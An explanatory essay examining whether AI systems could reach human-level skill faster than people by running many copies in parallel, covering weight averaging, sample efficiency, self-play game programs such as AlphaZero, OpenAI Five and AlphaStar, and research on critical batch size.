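# Could AI systems learn human-level abilities far faster than people, by practising in parallel and without rest?

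## The argument and how to measure learning speed

Most current AI is built with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself using examples or practice instead of following rules written by engineers. These programs can translate, write software and play board games, in some cases better than any person. People acquire comparable abilities slowly. A child takes several years to speak fluently, and a surgeon or concert pianist needs a further decade or more of training. Some researchers and writers have argued that machines could learn the same abilities in months or even days, because software has some properties that brains lack.

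The argument runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: A trained program is a file of numbers, and anyone with enough computers can run many copies of it.

Premise 2: The copies can practise at the same time, each on different material.

Premise 3: Copies need no sleep, meals or holidays.

Premise 4: On fast enough hardware, a copy may get through an hour's worth of practice in less than an hour.

Premise 5: Copies can pool what they learn, so that each ends up with the lessons of all.

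Conclusion: A program could reach a human level of ability in a small fraction of the calendar time that a person needs.

Nobody seriously disputes that people can copy software or that computers can run all night. The claims about pooling lessons and the speed of practice are more disputable. The list also omits another disputable point, which is how much practice a machine needs to learn a given thing. If a machine needs a million times as much practice as a person, ten thousand copies will not make up the difference.

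### How a neural network learns

These AI systems are neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on them, explains how they work in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025). Neurons in the brain send pings to one another. Each ping adds charge to the neuron that receives it, and a stronger connection adds more. A neuron that collects enough charge sends out its own pings. The brain learns by changing the strengths of these connections. An artificial network simulates the neurons and connections, and has a rule for changing the connection strengths. Programmers can write this rule in a few lines of code, and the network uses it to learn the strengths, which can number in the trillions, from data.

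These strengths are numbers called weights, and they hold what the network learned in training. A network together with its weights is a model, and each running instance of a model is a copy.

Training usually starts from random weights. The training program shows the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, and works out for every weight whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have reduced the error. The resulting list of directions, with one number per weight, is called the gradient, and the standard method for computing it is backpropagation. The program then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This update is called a training step. Each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the steps have to happen one after another, no matter how many computers are available.

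Within a step there is plenty of room for parallel work. The program normally takes a whole batch of examples, computes a gradient for each, and averages them into a single update. None of these computations depends on the others, so a thousand processors can handle a thousand examples in about the time that one processor needs for one. (Beyond a certain point, the critical batch size, adding more examples to each step saves little time.)

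Processing examples in batches shuts out one of the ways a brain learns from a single example, as Hinton explained in Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*. Brains seem to make temporary changes to their connections as well as lasting ones. Someone who has just heard the word "cucumber" will recognise it more easily through noisy headphones five minutes later. Artificial networks mostly do without such temporary changes, because if each example altered the weights, the examples in a batch would no longer run on the same weights and the computer could not process them together.

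What counts as an example depends on the kind of training. A language model, the sort of network behind a chatbot, learns mainly by predicting the next word in existing text. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions without being given the right answer, and training makes the actions that earn a reward (for winning a game or passing a test, say) more likely. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, began by imitating human players and then improved by playing against itself. Reinforcement learning is the closest to what people mean by practice. Its speed depends partly on how long the program must wait for the result of each action, whereas the text used to train a language model is available from the start.

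A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. A chatbot can still pick up a new rule during a conversation and follow it until the conversation ends. This is in-context learning, which means learning within one session from what the model has just seen, with no change to the weights. Continual learning would be lasting learning from use after release that leaves earlier skills intact. One obstacle to it is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills when engineers train it only on new material.

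### Copies that average their changes

*Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, describes thousands of identical digital agents that look at thousands of different datasets and pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. This is why, he wrote, chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He explained the process again in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. Each copy works out how it would change its weights to absorb the data it saw, and then every copy changes by the average of these proposals. With a trillion connections, the copies exchange something like a trillion bits, while people have to teach one another in sentences, which Hinton puts at about a hundred bits each.

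A hundred bits per sentence is a reasonable rough estimate. *Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?*, a post on a personal blog, puts speech at around 39 to 60 bits a second, which gives 78 to 120 bits for a two-second sentence. At that rate, one person speaking without pause would need about 500 to 800 years to pass on a trillion bits.

Even so, the comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because a trillion-bit message can contain far less than a trillion bits of new information. If a copy has read one page, the change it proposes to its trillion weights contains no more new information about the world than the page did. Sharing that change helps because the other copies don't have to read the page. Ten thousand copies can read ten thousand different pages in the time it takes to read one, and afterwards each carries some effect of all the reading.

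A little algebra shows why this works. Let N copies start from the same weights w, and let copy number i compute the gradient gᵢ from its own data. If η is a small number that sets the size of the step, averaging gives

new weights = w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

For one step, averaging across the N copies gives exactly the same result as training a single network on all N sets of data as one batch, provided the sets are the same size. This stops being true once the copies take many steps without sharing, because each then computes its gradients from different weights. Hinton's description in the Sana interview allows for this, since the copies begin with the same weights, do "a tiny bit of learning" and share again.

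Averaging also depends on that common starting point. Suppose two tiny networks recognise shapes equally well, but in one, neuron A responds to vertical lines and neuron B to horizontal lines, while in the other the roles are reversed. If their weights are averaged position by position, both neurons in the resulting network respond weakly to both kinds of line, and the network can no longer tell them apart. Networks trained from different random starting weights differ like this in many places, so a weight in one has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in the other. Copies of one model do not have this problem, at least while their weights stay similar.

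Brains are even worse off. Hinton told Sana that the weights in his brain are no good for any other brain, because individual neurons differ and what each person learns makes use of those differences. Some computer chips have a similar limitation. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes hardware that stores weights as electrical conductances. The devices vary and engineers can set them only imperfectly, so a network that works on one chip loses accuracy on another. This is called "mortal computation" because the learned solution is lost when the hardware stops working. A mortal learner can still teach by distillation, in which the pupil adjusts its weights until it would have given the teacher's answers. In his abstract, Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

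A physicist disputed this account in a Korean-language OhmyNews article, *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* (roughly, "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"). The physicist argued that Hinton's way of talking leads the public to picture chatbots learning from everyone in real time, whereas today's language models learn mostly before release. They seem to learn during a conversation because the system stores earlier text and feeds it back to the model. The physicist also asked what happens when one copy's data would raise a weight and another's would lower it.

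The point about chatbots is a fair correction, but it concerns how companies run their models and does not affect the algebra. Conflicting changes are a smaller problem than they sound, because they occur in every ordinary batch, where averaging cancels them and keeps what most of the examples have in common. A lesson that only one copy has learned is harder to share, since averaging across 10,000 copies keeps one ten-thousandth of that copy's change. The article quotes Hinton as comparing the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns. Plain averaging does not achieve this, because it passes on one copy's lesson much more weakly than a lesson many copies have learned, unless the same lesson keeps recurring.

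### Twenty years of common sense

The best-known statement of the opposite view is in a novella, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Chiang, 2010). In it, a company breeds digital creatures called "digients" and sells them as pets for customers to teach. Ana, a former zookeeper, spends years raising one. After failing to interest a firm that wants superhuman AI, she concludes that common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to produce, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible", meaning that no shorter procedure gives the same result.

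This is a character's bitter thought. Earlier in the same meeting, Ana had argued nearly the reverse, that a society of digients could run at high speed and produce programming geniuses, though she was far from confident of it. Chiang told Julien Crockett, in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (2025), that his stories are mostly motivated by philosophical questions, which he looks for ways to dramatise. The twenty-year claim deserves attention because it clearly states a position that many people find plausible, but it isn't based on any measurement.

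The story also allows more speeding up than the slogan implies. Newborn digients spend a few months of their own time learning to see and move, which the company runs in about a week. It slows them to real time only when they are ready for language and social contact, because a human trainer must then be present. They have something like sleep, but the company can speed that up too, and trainers in Australia and England take over when the American office closes. Some owners share a digient with people in other time zones so that it matures sooner. In most of the book, then, the need for human teachers limits how fast digients learn.

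Ana also grants that anyone could copy a grown digient without limit. The twenty years would have to pass only once, and every copy would keep the experience gained in them. Her claim instead challenges the assumption that the years lived by many copies add up. Twenty digients that have each lived one year do not have the equivalent of twenty years' experience if the lessons of the tenth year make sense only to a digient that has lived through the previous nine.

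### Time, experience and computation

Disputes about learning speed are often confused because people mean different things by "fast". Wall-clock time is the calendar time a learner spends learning, however many copies of it are working. Experience is the total practice or data that all its copies take in. Computation is the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform in the process.

If a thousand copies practise for one day and pool the results, they gain about 2.7 years of experience in one day of wall-clock time. It is then correct to say either that the program learned the skill overnight or that it needed years of practice. Computation depends on the amount of experience, the size of the network, and how much calculation goes into each moment of practice. A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before each move does far more computation per game than one that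 moves at once. A machine can easily learn a skill in less wall-clock time than a person while needing far more experience and energy. Hinton, who spent his last years at Google looking for more energy-efficient hardware, contrasted something like a megawatt for the machines with about 30 watts for a brain.

How little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill is its sample efficiency. A simple formula connects it with the number of copies:

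T = kH / (N · s)

H is the number of hours of practice a person needs to learn a skill, and k is how many times as much experience the machine needs, so a machine with poor sample efficiency has a high k. N is the number of copies, and s is their speed relative to real time. T is the wall-clock time in hours, assuming the copies run day and night.

At about fourteen waking hours a day, a child is awake for roughly 25,500 hours in the first five years of life. If a machine needs a thousand times as much experience, it needs 25.5 million hours. Ten thousand copies running in real time would each do 2,550 hours, which takes about 106 days. If the machine needs a million times as much experience as the child, the same ten thousand copies would take about 290 years. The table gives other combinations for the same 25,500 hours; all the values of k are illustrative.

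| Extra experience needed (k) | Copies (N) | Speed (s) | Wall-clock time (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | about 2,900 years |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 | about 106 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | about 290 years |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 2.9 years |

With k at a million and copies running in real time, a developer would need around 580,000 copies just to match the child's five years. Money can buy more copies, but it is less useful for lowering k, which depends on the method of learning, and sometimes it can't raise s. A copy that plays a simulated game can play it at many times normal speed, but one that talks to a person or moves a robot arm has to wait for the person or the arm. A change that lowers k can also limit s. In an October 2023 lecture reported by the University of Toronto (2023), Hinton said that neural networks could learn much faster if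 they manipulated the physical world. Handling real objects might therefore lower k but limit s to about 1.

The formula is exact only if the experience splits perfectly among the copies, so that every copy's hour is equally useful, no work is duplicated and no time is lost exchanging updates. Training steps that must follow one another already break that condition to some degree, so it is safer to treat T as the least time the job could take. The value of k varies with the skill and with the model's earlier training. A model that has already been trained on a large part of the internet may need far less practice at a new task than one that starts from random weights. H is also hard to measure, because a child spends those 25,500 hours learning to walk, eat and get along with other children as well as to talk.

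The same formula covers Hinton's and Chiang's arguments. Hinton's copies make N very large. Ana's rule amounts to setting N to 1, because experience cannot be split among copies, and s to 1, because the teacher is human. With both at 1, even a machine as sample-efficient as a person (k = 1) needs all of H.

The premise about rest matters least. A person who sleeps eight hours a day has sixteen left, so a learner that never sleeps gains a factor of 24/16, or 1.5. Against someone who practises only during a 40-hour working week, a machine that uses all 168 hours gains a factor of 4.2. The fair comparison depends on the skill, since children are exposed to language nearly all the time they are awake, whereas most people learn a trade at work. Both factors are tiny compared with the factor of ten thousand from copying. If the ten thousand copies in the example stopped for eight hours every night,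 they would need 159 days instead of 106. The factor of 1.5 also assumes that sleep contributes nothing to learning, which is doubtful because brains seem to do some of the work of learning during sleep.

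## Game-playing programs that practised for centuries in days

The clearest successes of parallel practice date from 2017 to 2019, when the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI trained programs to play well-known games at or near the level of the best people, and sometimes well above it. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, a war game in which each player runs an economy and an army in real time. These programs are old for the field, but the companies published enough detail to work out how much each one practised, on what hardware and for how long.

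### How self-play works

All three programs relied on self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero is the simplest case, because it started from random weights and saw no human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. Copies play each other. The network takes in a board position and puts out a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result. Before moving, the program explores 800 continuations, spending more of them on moves that the network rates highly. It then tends to choose the move it explored most. The same network plays both sides.
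2. The games become training data. When a game ends, the rules give a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each position, the program also keeps π, the share of the search that went to each move.
3. The training program updates the weights, θ, to reduce the error

   l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to the search results, so the network gradually learns to predict moves that it previously needed the search to find. The last part keeps the weights small.
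4. The new weights go back to the copies, which play their next games slightly better.

One advantage of this loop is that the opponent improves along with the learner. A beginner who only played grandmasters would lose every game and learn little about which moves were good.

The new weights also have to reach the copies quickly. Early in the OpenAI Five project, the copies finished whole games before sending their data, which could be several hours old by the time the training program used it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that updates computed from such data were "often useless or destructive". In the final system, copies sent data after every 34 seconds of game play and fetched new weights about once a minute.

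### Chess, shogi and Go in hours

DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks, to play AlphaZero's games and another 64 to train its networks on those games. It trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, each for 700,000 steps. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go.

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version then played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. It beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and won 60 of 100 Go games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program. All these opponents were programs, but chess programs had been stronger than any human for years.

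In those nine hours of chess training, AlphaZero played 44 million games, or about 1,360 every second. At 40 milliseconds a move and roughly 80 moves a game, each game lasted about 3.2 seconds, so about 4,300 games must have been in progress at any moment, close to one for each of the 5,000 TPUs. Each copy played about 1,100 times faster than a person who takes an hour over a game. AlphaZero therefore had both many copies (a large N) and fast copies (a large s).

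The figure of 44 million games understates the program's computation, because it explored 800 continuations for each move, or about 64,000 per game. These don't count as extra experience, just as a chess player who thinks through a line at the board wouldn't count it as another game.

### Dota 2 in ten months

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units. OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. According to OpenAI (2019), it had played about 45,000 years of games against itself by the time it faced the world champions, an average of 250 years a day. That average must exclude the days when training made no progress, because Berner and colleagues report 180 days of training, spread over ten months by restarts and reversals.

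Such figures also depend on whether each player's time is counted separately. In 2018, OpenAI announced that an earlier version played 180 years of games a day, using 256 graphics processors (GPUs) and 128,000 ordinary processor cores. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) multiplied this by the five players on a team to get 900 years a day. The same method would turn the 45,000 years into 225,000.

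Berner and colleagues ran the games at about half of real-time speed, because their machines could then handle slightly more than twice as many at once. At that speed, 250 years of play a day requires roughly 180,000 simultaneous games. So s was only about 0.5, and the whole saving in time came from N. Increasing N also had diminishing returns. In small-scale tests, an eightfold increase in batch size made early training only about 2.5 times faster, the kind of limit that the critical batch size describes.

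In August 2018, after about 10,000 years of practice, OpenAI Five lost to professionals. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI attributed the difference to eight times more training computation. It then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games, including 3,140 that the human side abandoned, and 29 teams beat it.

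However, the program played a reduced version of Dota 2. It used 17 of the 117 characters, or heroes, and bought items according to hand-written rules. OpenAI also spent several weeks training versions with up to 25 heroes, which played at about the 95th percentile of players but did not reach professional level before the match.

### StarCraft II in 44 days

StarCraft II was too hard to learn from scratch by self-play. A player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before finding out who won. A program that moves at random will almost never build an air force and use it well enough to learn that doing so helps it win.

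DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar to predict the actions of human players in the top 22%, using 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone made AlphaStar better than 84% of human players (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). In a smaller experiment, DeepMind compared versions on a rating scale where a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. A version that made full use of human data scored 1,540, while one that used none scored 149.

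DeepMind tested a preliminary version of AlphaStar in December 2018. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reported that each agent, or separately trained player, had up to 200 years of play in 14 days. The program beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. But it could take in everything visible on the map at once, whereas people have to move a camera. A prototype that did use the camera, trained for only seven days, lost to MaNa. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* discusses how AlphaStar and people differed in view and in speed of action. These differences make it hard to say how good AlphaStar was at strategy.

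Self-play has another weakness in this game, which DeepMind's October 2019 post, also titled *AlphaStar*, illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. A program that favours rock learns to play paper against itself, then scissors, then rock again, and may repeat this cycle forever without improving. To address this, DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's alien or human "races", were trained to beat every opponent, and the other nine to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Each agent trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, playing 16,000 matches at a time. The final version, which saw the game through a camera view and had tighter limits on its rate of action, ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players.

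If the matches ran at normal speed, playing 16,000 at once for 44 days gave each agent about 1,900 years of play, and the league about 23,000 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has estimated that becoming a Dota professional takes 12,000 to 20,000 hours of practice. The table uses that range for people and assumes that a person would take an hour to play each board game.

| Learner | Processors | Wall-clock time | Experience | Years of nonstop play | Level reached |
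|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,064 TPUs | 9 hours | 44 million games | 5,000 | Beat Stockfish 28–0, with 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 5,064 TPUs | 12 hours | 24 million games | 2,700 | Beat Elmo 90–8, with 2 draws |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,064 TPUs | 34 hours | 21 million games | 2,400 | Beat AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| OpenAI Five | About 3,000 GPUs at peak, plus ordinary processors | 10 months, with 180 days of training | About 394 million hours | 45,000 | Beat the world champions 2–0 at a reduced game |
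| AlphaStar | 384 TPUs, plus about 50,000 processor cores | 44 days, after imitation | About 203 million hours across 12 agents | 23,000 | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| Human professional | One brain | 4 to 7 years at 8 hours a day | 12,000–20,000 hours | 1.4–2.3 | Professional |

### Did people learn StarCraft thousands of times faster?

Some critics argue that people learned StarCraft II more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar. They put AlphaStar's self-play at 60,000 years and compare it with a player who turns professional at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth, or about 23 years of play. The ratio is roughly 2,600. Real professionals are mostly younger and have played far less, so this assumption understates the human advantage.

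AlphaStar needed 44 days and a professional needs years, so the argument is really about sample efficiency.

The division is correct, but two estimates suggest that the critics' figure of 60,000 years is at least double what it should be. First, the league's matches would have had to run at about 2.6 times normal speed to reach it. Second, Vinyals and colleagues report that the training program for each agent processed about 50,000 steps a second, and that an agent waited on average 0.37 seconds of game time between steps. That makes about 18,500 seconds of play per second for each agent, or some 27,000 years for the whole league over 44 days. The true figure may be only half that, because the system used each piece of data twice.

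The critics' sum also leaves out the human games that AlphaStar imitated. At about ten minutes each, these amount to only 18 years of matches, compared with 23,000, but they had a large effect, as the rating of 149 without them indicates. Hours are a poor measure of this contribution because many people had spent far longer acquiring the skills that AlphaStar learned from the recordings.

A new StarCraft player can already see, read, use a mouse and understand what an army is for. Defenders of the machines say this earlier learning should count as training too. The critics already include it, because they count 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which is every waking hour of the player's life. They don't count whatever evolution built into the brain, which nobody knows how to convert into hours of practice.

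The ratio of machine experience to human experience therefore depends heavily on what one includes:

| AlphaStar's experience | Compared with every waking hour to age 35 | Compared with 12,000–20,000 hours of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 years (the critics' figure) | 2,600 | 26,000–44,000 |
| 23,000 years (whole league) | 990 | 10,000–17,000 |
| 1,900 years (one agent) | 83 | 840–1,400 |

The middle row is probably the fairest because each main agent depended on opponents that also needed practice, although the same league produced strong players for three races. On any row, the critics are right that AlphaStar was much less sample-efficient than a person.

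The obvious reply is that nobody needs to be sparing with cheap experience. DeepMind ran about four StarCraft matches on each processor core, and could get another thousand years of practice by renting more cores. OpenAI aimed to use each piece of game data only once and then throw it away. When its researchers tried using data two or three times, learning slowed by about half, so hoarding it would have gained them little. The totals in the table show how much practice these methods used when practice was nearly free, and they can't tell us how little a machine could get by with. (Tests on unfamiliar games, from Atari to the more recent ARC-AGI-3, bear more directly on that.)

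This seems right to me as far as these games go, but it does not extend to cases where experience is scarce.

OpenAI wrote that the amount of experience its methods need "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment", and named reducing it as a next challenge. Useful experience can be scarce even inside a game. A human opponent who finds a weakness in AlphaStar can exploit it in the next match, while the program's weights stay the same. Retraining it against that person's style would require games that only that person can supply. Vinyals and colleagues note that their anonymous online matches did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against repeated play.

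### What made the practice cheap

Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could master any competitive two-team game that computers can simulate "in parallel across hundreds of thousands of instances". This requirement is demanding, and the three programs met it because games have some unusual features.

These programs depended most on an exact simulator. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to look ahead and to score finished games. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are software, so the programs could practise in the same game they would finally be tested on, whereas a simulator for robots can only approximate the real world. Researchers still depended on the games' owners for access. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), DeepMind worked with StarCraft's publisher, Blizzard, to release a version for research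 in 2017. The games also changed, and OpenAI had to move its program to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG.

A copy that loses a game of chess can also start another at once, and losing does no damage. This allowed the programs to begin by playing millions of terrible games. Learning to drive that way on real roads would cause many crashes.

A game also provides a clear score, though sometimes a late one. AlphaZero could learn from wins, draws and losses alone. A Dota 2 game lasts about 20,000 steps, so OpenAI's staff added smaller rewards for events such as collecting resources, and found these important for successful training. People had to decide what counted as progress only once, at the start, and a computer could then apply their decision to every game.

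Finally, no copy had to wait for a person. The programs played against versions of themselves, and the rules of the game determined who had won. AlphaStar did need human games, but Blizzard already had recordings of them, so the program could train on them as fast as the hardware allowed.

It is hard to predict how much practice a program will need to learn a new game, so developers find out by running it. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook with a preface from April 2020, Plaat (2026) traces a progression from programs built around hand-written knowledge of one game to self-play methods that generate their own examples and work for several games. Plaat adds that most of the famous advances came from experiments and engineering, and that a comprehensive theory of this kind of learning is still to come.

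Engineers also have to work out which design to train. During OpenAI Five's ten months of training, they changed the network or the game more than twenty times, transferring the learned weights across each change in a procedure they called surgery. They then trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computation to train, and it won over 98% of its games against the original. Much of the ten months therefore went into human trial and error over the design, which running more copies of the player could have done little to shorten.

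## Splitting one learner's experience among many copies

The game programs could divide their practice among copies because one game of chess hardly depends on another. Much of what people learn is harder to divide. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, imagined making ten identical copies of a model akin to an eight-year-old's mind. For the next hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a television show about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Byrnes asked whether someone could then combine everything the copies learned into one model that is no worse than if it had done all ten activities in turn.

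Byrnes guessed that machine-learning engineers would say yes, because they have done similar things for years, and that biologists would say no, because brains never evolved to do it. His own answer fell in between. People have to learn some things in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation, and exponentiation long before advanced algebra. But he was cautiously optimistic that a learner could fit thirty years of experience into less time if its copies studied sufficiently different subjects, and merged and separated again often enough. He did not know whether it would take fifteen years, five or two.

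Someone replying in the same exchange was more confident. They argued that animals cannot split and merge, so their learning one thing at a time is no evidence that their method of learning requires it. They added that harder and more varied tasks let a learner use larger batches, so a system that learned from text, video, pictures and games at once might make good use of as many copies as its developers could afford. One image-recognition network trained in 3,000 steps when every step used the whole dataset, compared with 117,000 steps on small batches.

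### Why averaging helps and then stops helping

Ideally, each training step would follow the true gradient, which is the gradient averaged over all the experience the learner might meet. In practice, the program averages over a batch, which gives an estimate with some random error. Larger batches reduce this error, but with diminishing returns, as in opinion polls. A poll of 1,000 people is much more reliable than a poll of ten, but a pollster who has already asked 100,000 people learns almost nothing by asking another 100,000.

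McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Averaging over B independent examples divides the variance of the estimate by B. If the program also chooses the best step size for that amount of noise, then

progress per step = (greatest possible progress) / (1 + B_noise / B)

The noise scale, B_noise, measures how much the gradients from single examples vary. In its simplest form, it is their total variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient. When the batch size B is far below B_noise, doubling B nearly doubles the progress of each step. When B is far above B_noise, two different batches give almost the same gradient, so the second adds very little.

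Even with a perfect gradient, training would take more than one step. The gradient gives the slope only at the current weights, and the slope changes as the weights move. Similarly, a walker in thick fog who knows exactly which way is downhill still can't reach the bottom of the valley in one leap, because the path bends.

Over a whole training run, these effects lead to two relations:

S = S_min (1 + B_crit / B)

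E = E_min (1 + B / B_crit)

S is the number of steps, and E the amount of experience, needed to reach a given level of skill. S_min is the fewest steps that could suffice, with unlimited experience in each step. E_min is the least experience that could suffice, with unlimited steps. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min. A learner that trains at this batch size needs twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum experience.

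Suppose a model learns some skill by talking to people, with S_min = 10,000 and B_crit = 1,000 conversations, so that E_min is 10 million. Each conversation takes ten minutes, every copy holds one conversation per step, and the update itself takes no time. (These numbers are invented.)

| Copies talking at once (B) | Steps | Conversations | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.01 million | 10.01 million | 190 years |
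| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million | 139 days |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million | 76 days |
| 100,000 | 10,100 | 1.01 billion | 70 days |

The first thousand copies cut the time by a factor of 500 while only doubling the number of conversations. Using a hundred times as many copies then halves the time again, but requires fifty times as many conversations. No number of copies can bring the time below 69 days, because 10,000 ten-minute conversations still have to happen one after another.

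The earlier formula, T = kH / (N · s), has no such floor, so doubling the number of copies always halves the predicted time. That is roughly right below the critical batch size, but above it the formula badly underestimates the time needed. To go faster past that point, a developer has to shorten the conversations or find a learning method that needs fewer steps.

### How large a useful batch is

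The critical batch size varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues measured values from about 20 images, for a small network that compressed and reconstructed pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for five-a-side Dota 2. One-against-one Dota, on a restricted part of the map, had a lower noise scale. This supports the claim that complicated tasks leave room for more copies. Each game supplies a long series of observations, so 10 million observations amount to far fewer than 10 million games.

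They also found that the critical batch size typically grows at least tenfold during training. Extra copies are therefore least useful early in training. At first, almost any page of English teaches a network the same things, such as that "the" is a common word, so reading a thousand pages at once is little better than reading a few. Once the network has learned these easy things, different pages teach it different things.

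Since 2024, several groups have measured the critical batch size directly on language models, counting text in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. They defined the critical size more strictly, as the batch size at which training takes 20% more steps than it would with perfect sharing. By the 2018 formula, that is roughly a fifth of B_crit. The critical size barely changed across models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text, but it grew when they trained one model on more text.

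*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with the older definition and a different training set-up. In both studies the critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the amount of training text. If that holds, a hundred times as much text allows a batch ten times as large, so the number of steps grows only tenfold. A machine that needs a hundred times as much experience would then need only about ten times as long, provided its developer can pay for the extra copies. Nobody knows whether the same relationship holds for skills that a model learns by acting.

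Merrill, Arora and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI made the most direct measurements in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). The team took saved versions of the institute's OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, from different points in training. They started several short runs from each with different batch sizes, and after 2 billion tokens they looked for the largest batch size that still performed as well as smaller ones. This critical batch size began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. A document of that length takes perhaps twenty minutes to read aloud, so a single training step could use something like 1,400 hours of speech with little waste, far more than the ten hours in Byrnes's example.

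Merrill and colleagues used the same measurements to train a 1-billion-weight model faster. They started with small batches and doubled the batch size twice as the critical batch size rose. The model ended up slightly better than the original and took 43% fewer training steps.

They also found that the 2018 method's noise scale underestimated the critical batch size of the OLMo models by several orders of magnitude. This is probably because the theory assumes a simpler update rule than the one engineers use for language models. The relation between steps and experience has held up better. Bergsma and colleagues found that it fitted their runs well except at very small batch sizes.

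That exception matters for anyone reading the first row of the conversation table. The 2018 relation implies that a batch of one always uses experience most efficiently, whereas in practice, as Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out, the best batch size grows with the amount of text. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) accordingly distinguishes this optimal size, which gives the best final model, from the critical size. Schaipp proposes a different law for the prediction error:

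error = E₀ + A / N^α + B / M^β + C / K^γ

Here N is the number of weights, M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps, and the other symbols are constants that Schaipp fitted to existing training runs. A very large batch makes the third term negligible but doesn't change the fourth. The law therefore has a similar floor, because adding copies cannot replace steps.

Training methods also affect how large a batch can usefully be. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The final errors differed by no more than 0.004, although the smallest batch took about 40,000 steps and the largest about 5,000. All these batches were below the critical size.

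All these models learned from existing text, but in reinforcement learning a model has to produce its own attempts. Li, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent trained an already capable language model on 4,853 mathematics problems until it scored 77% on two years of a difficult American school competition (*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, 2026). They kept the hardware the same and changed only the number of attempted solutions in each update, adjusting the step size to match.

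| Attempts per update | Updates | Total attempts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

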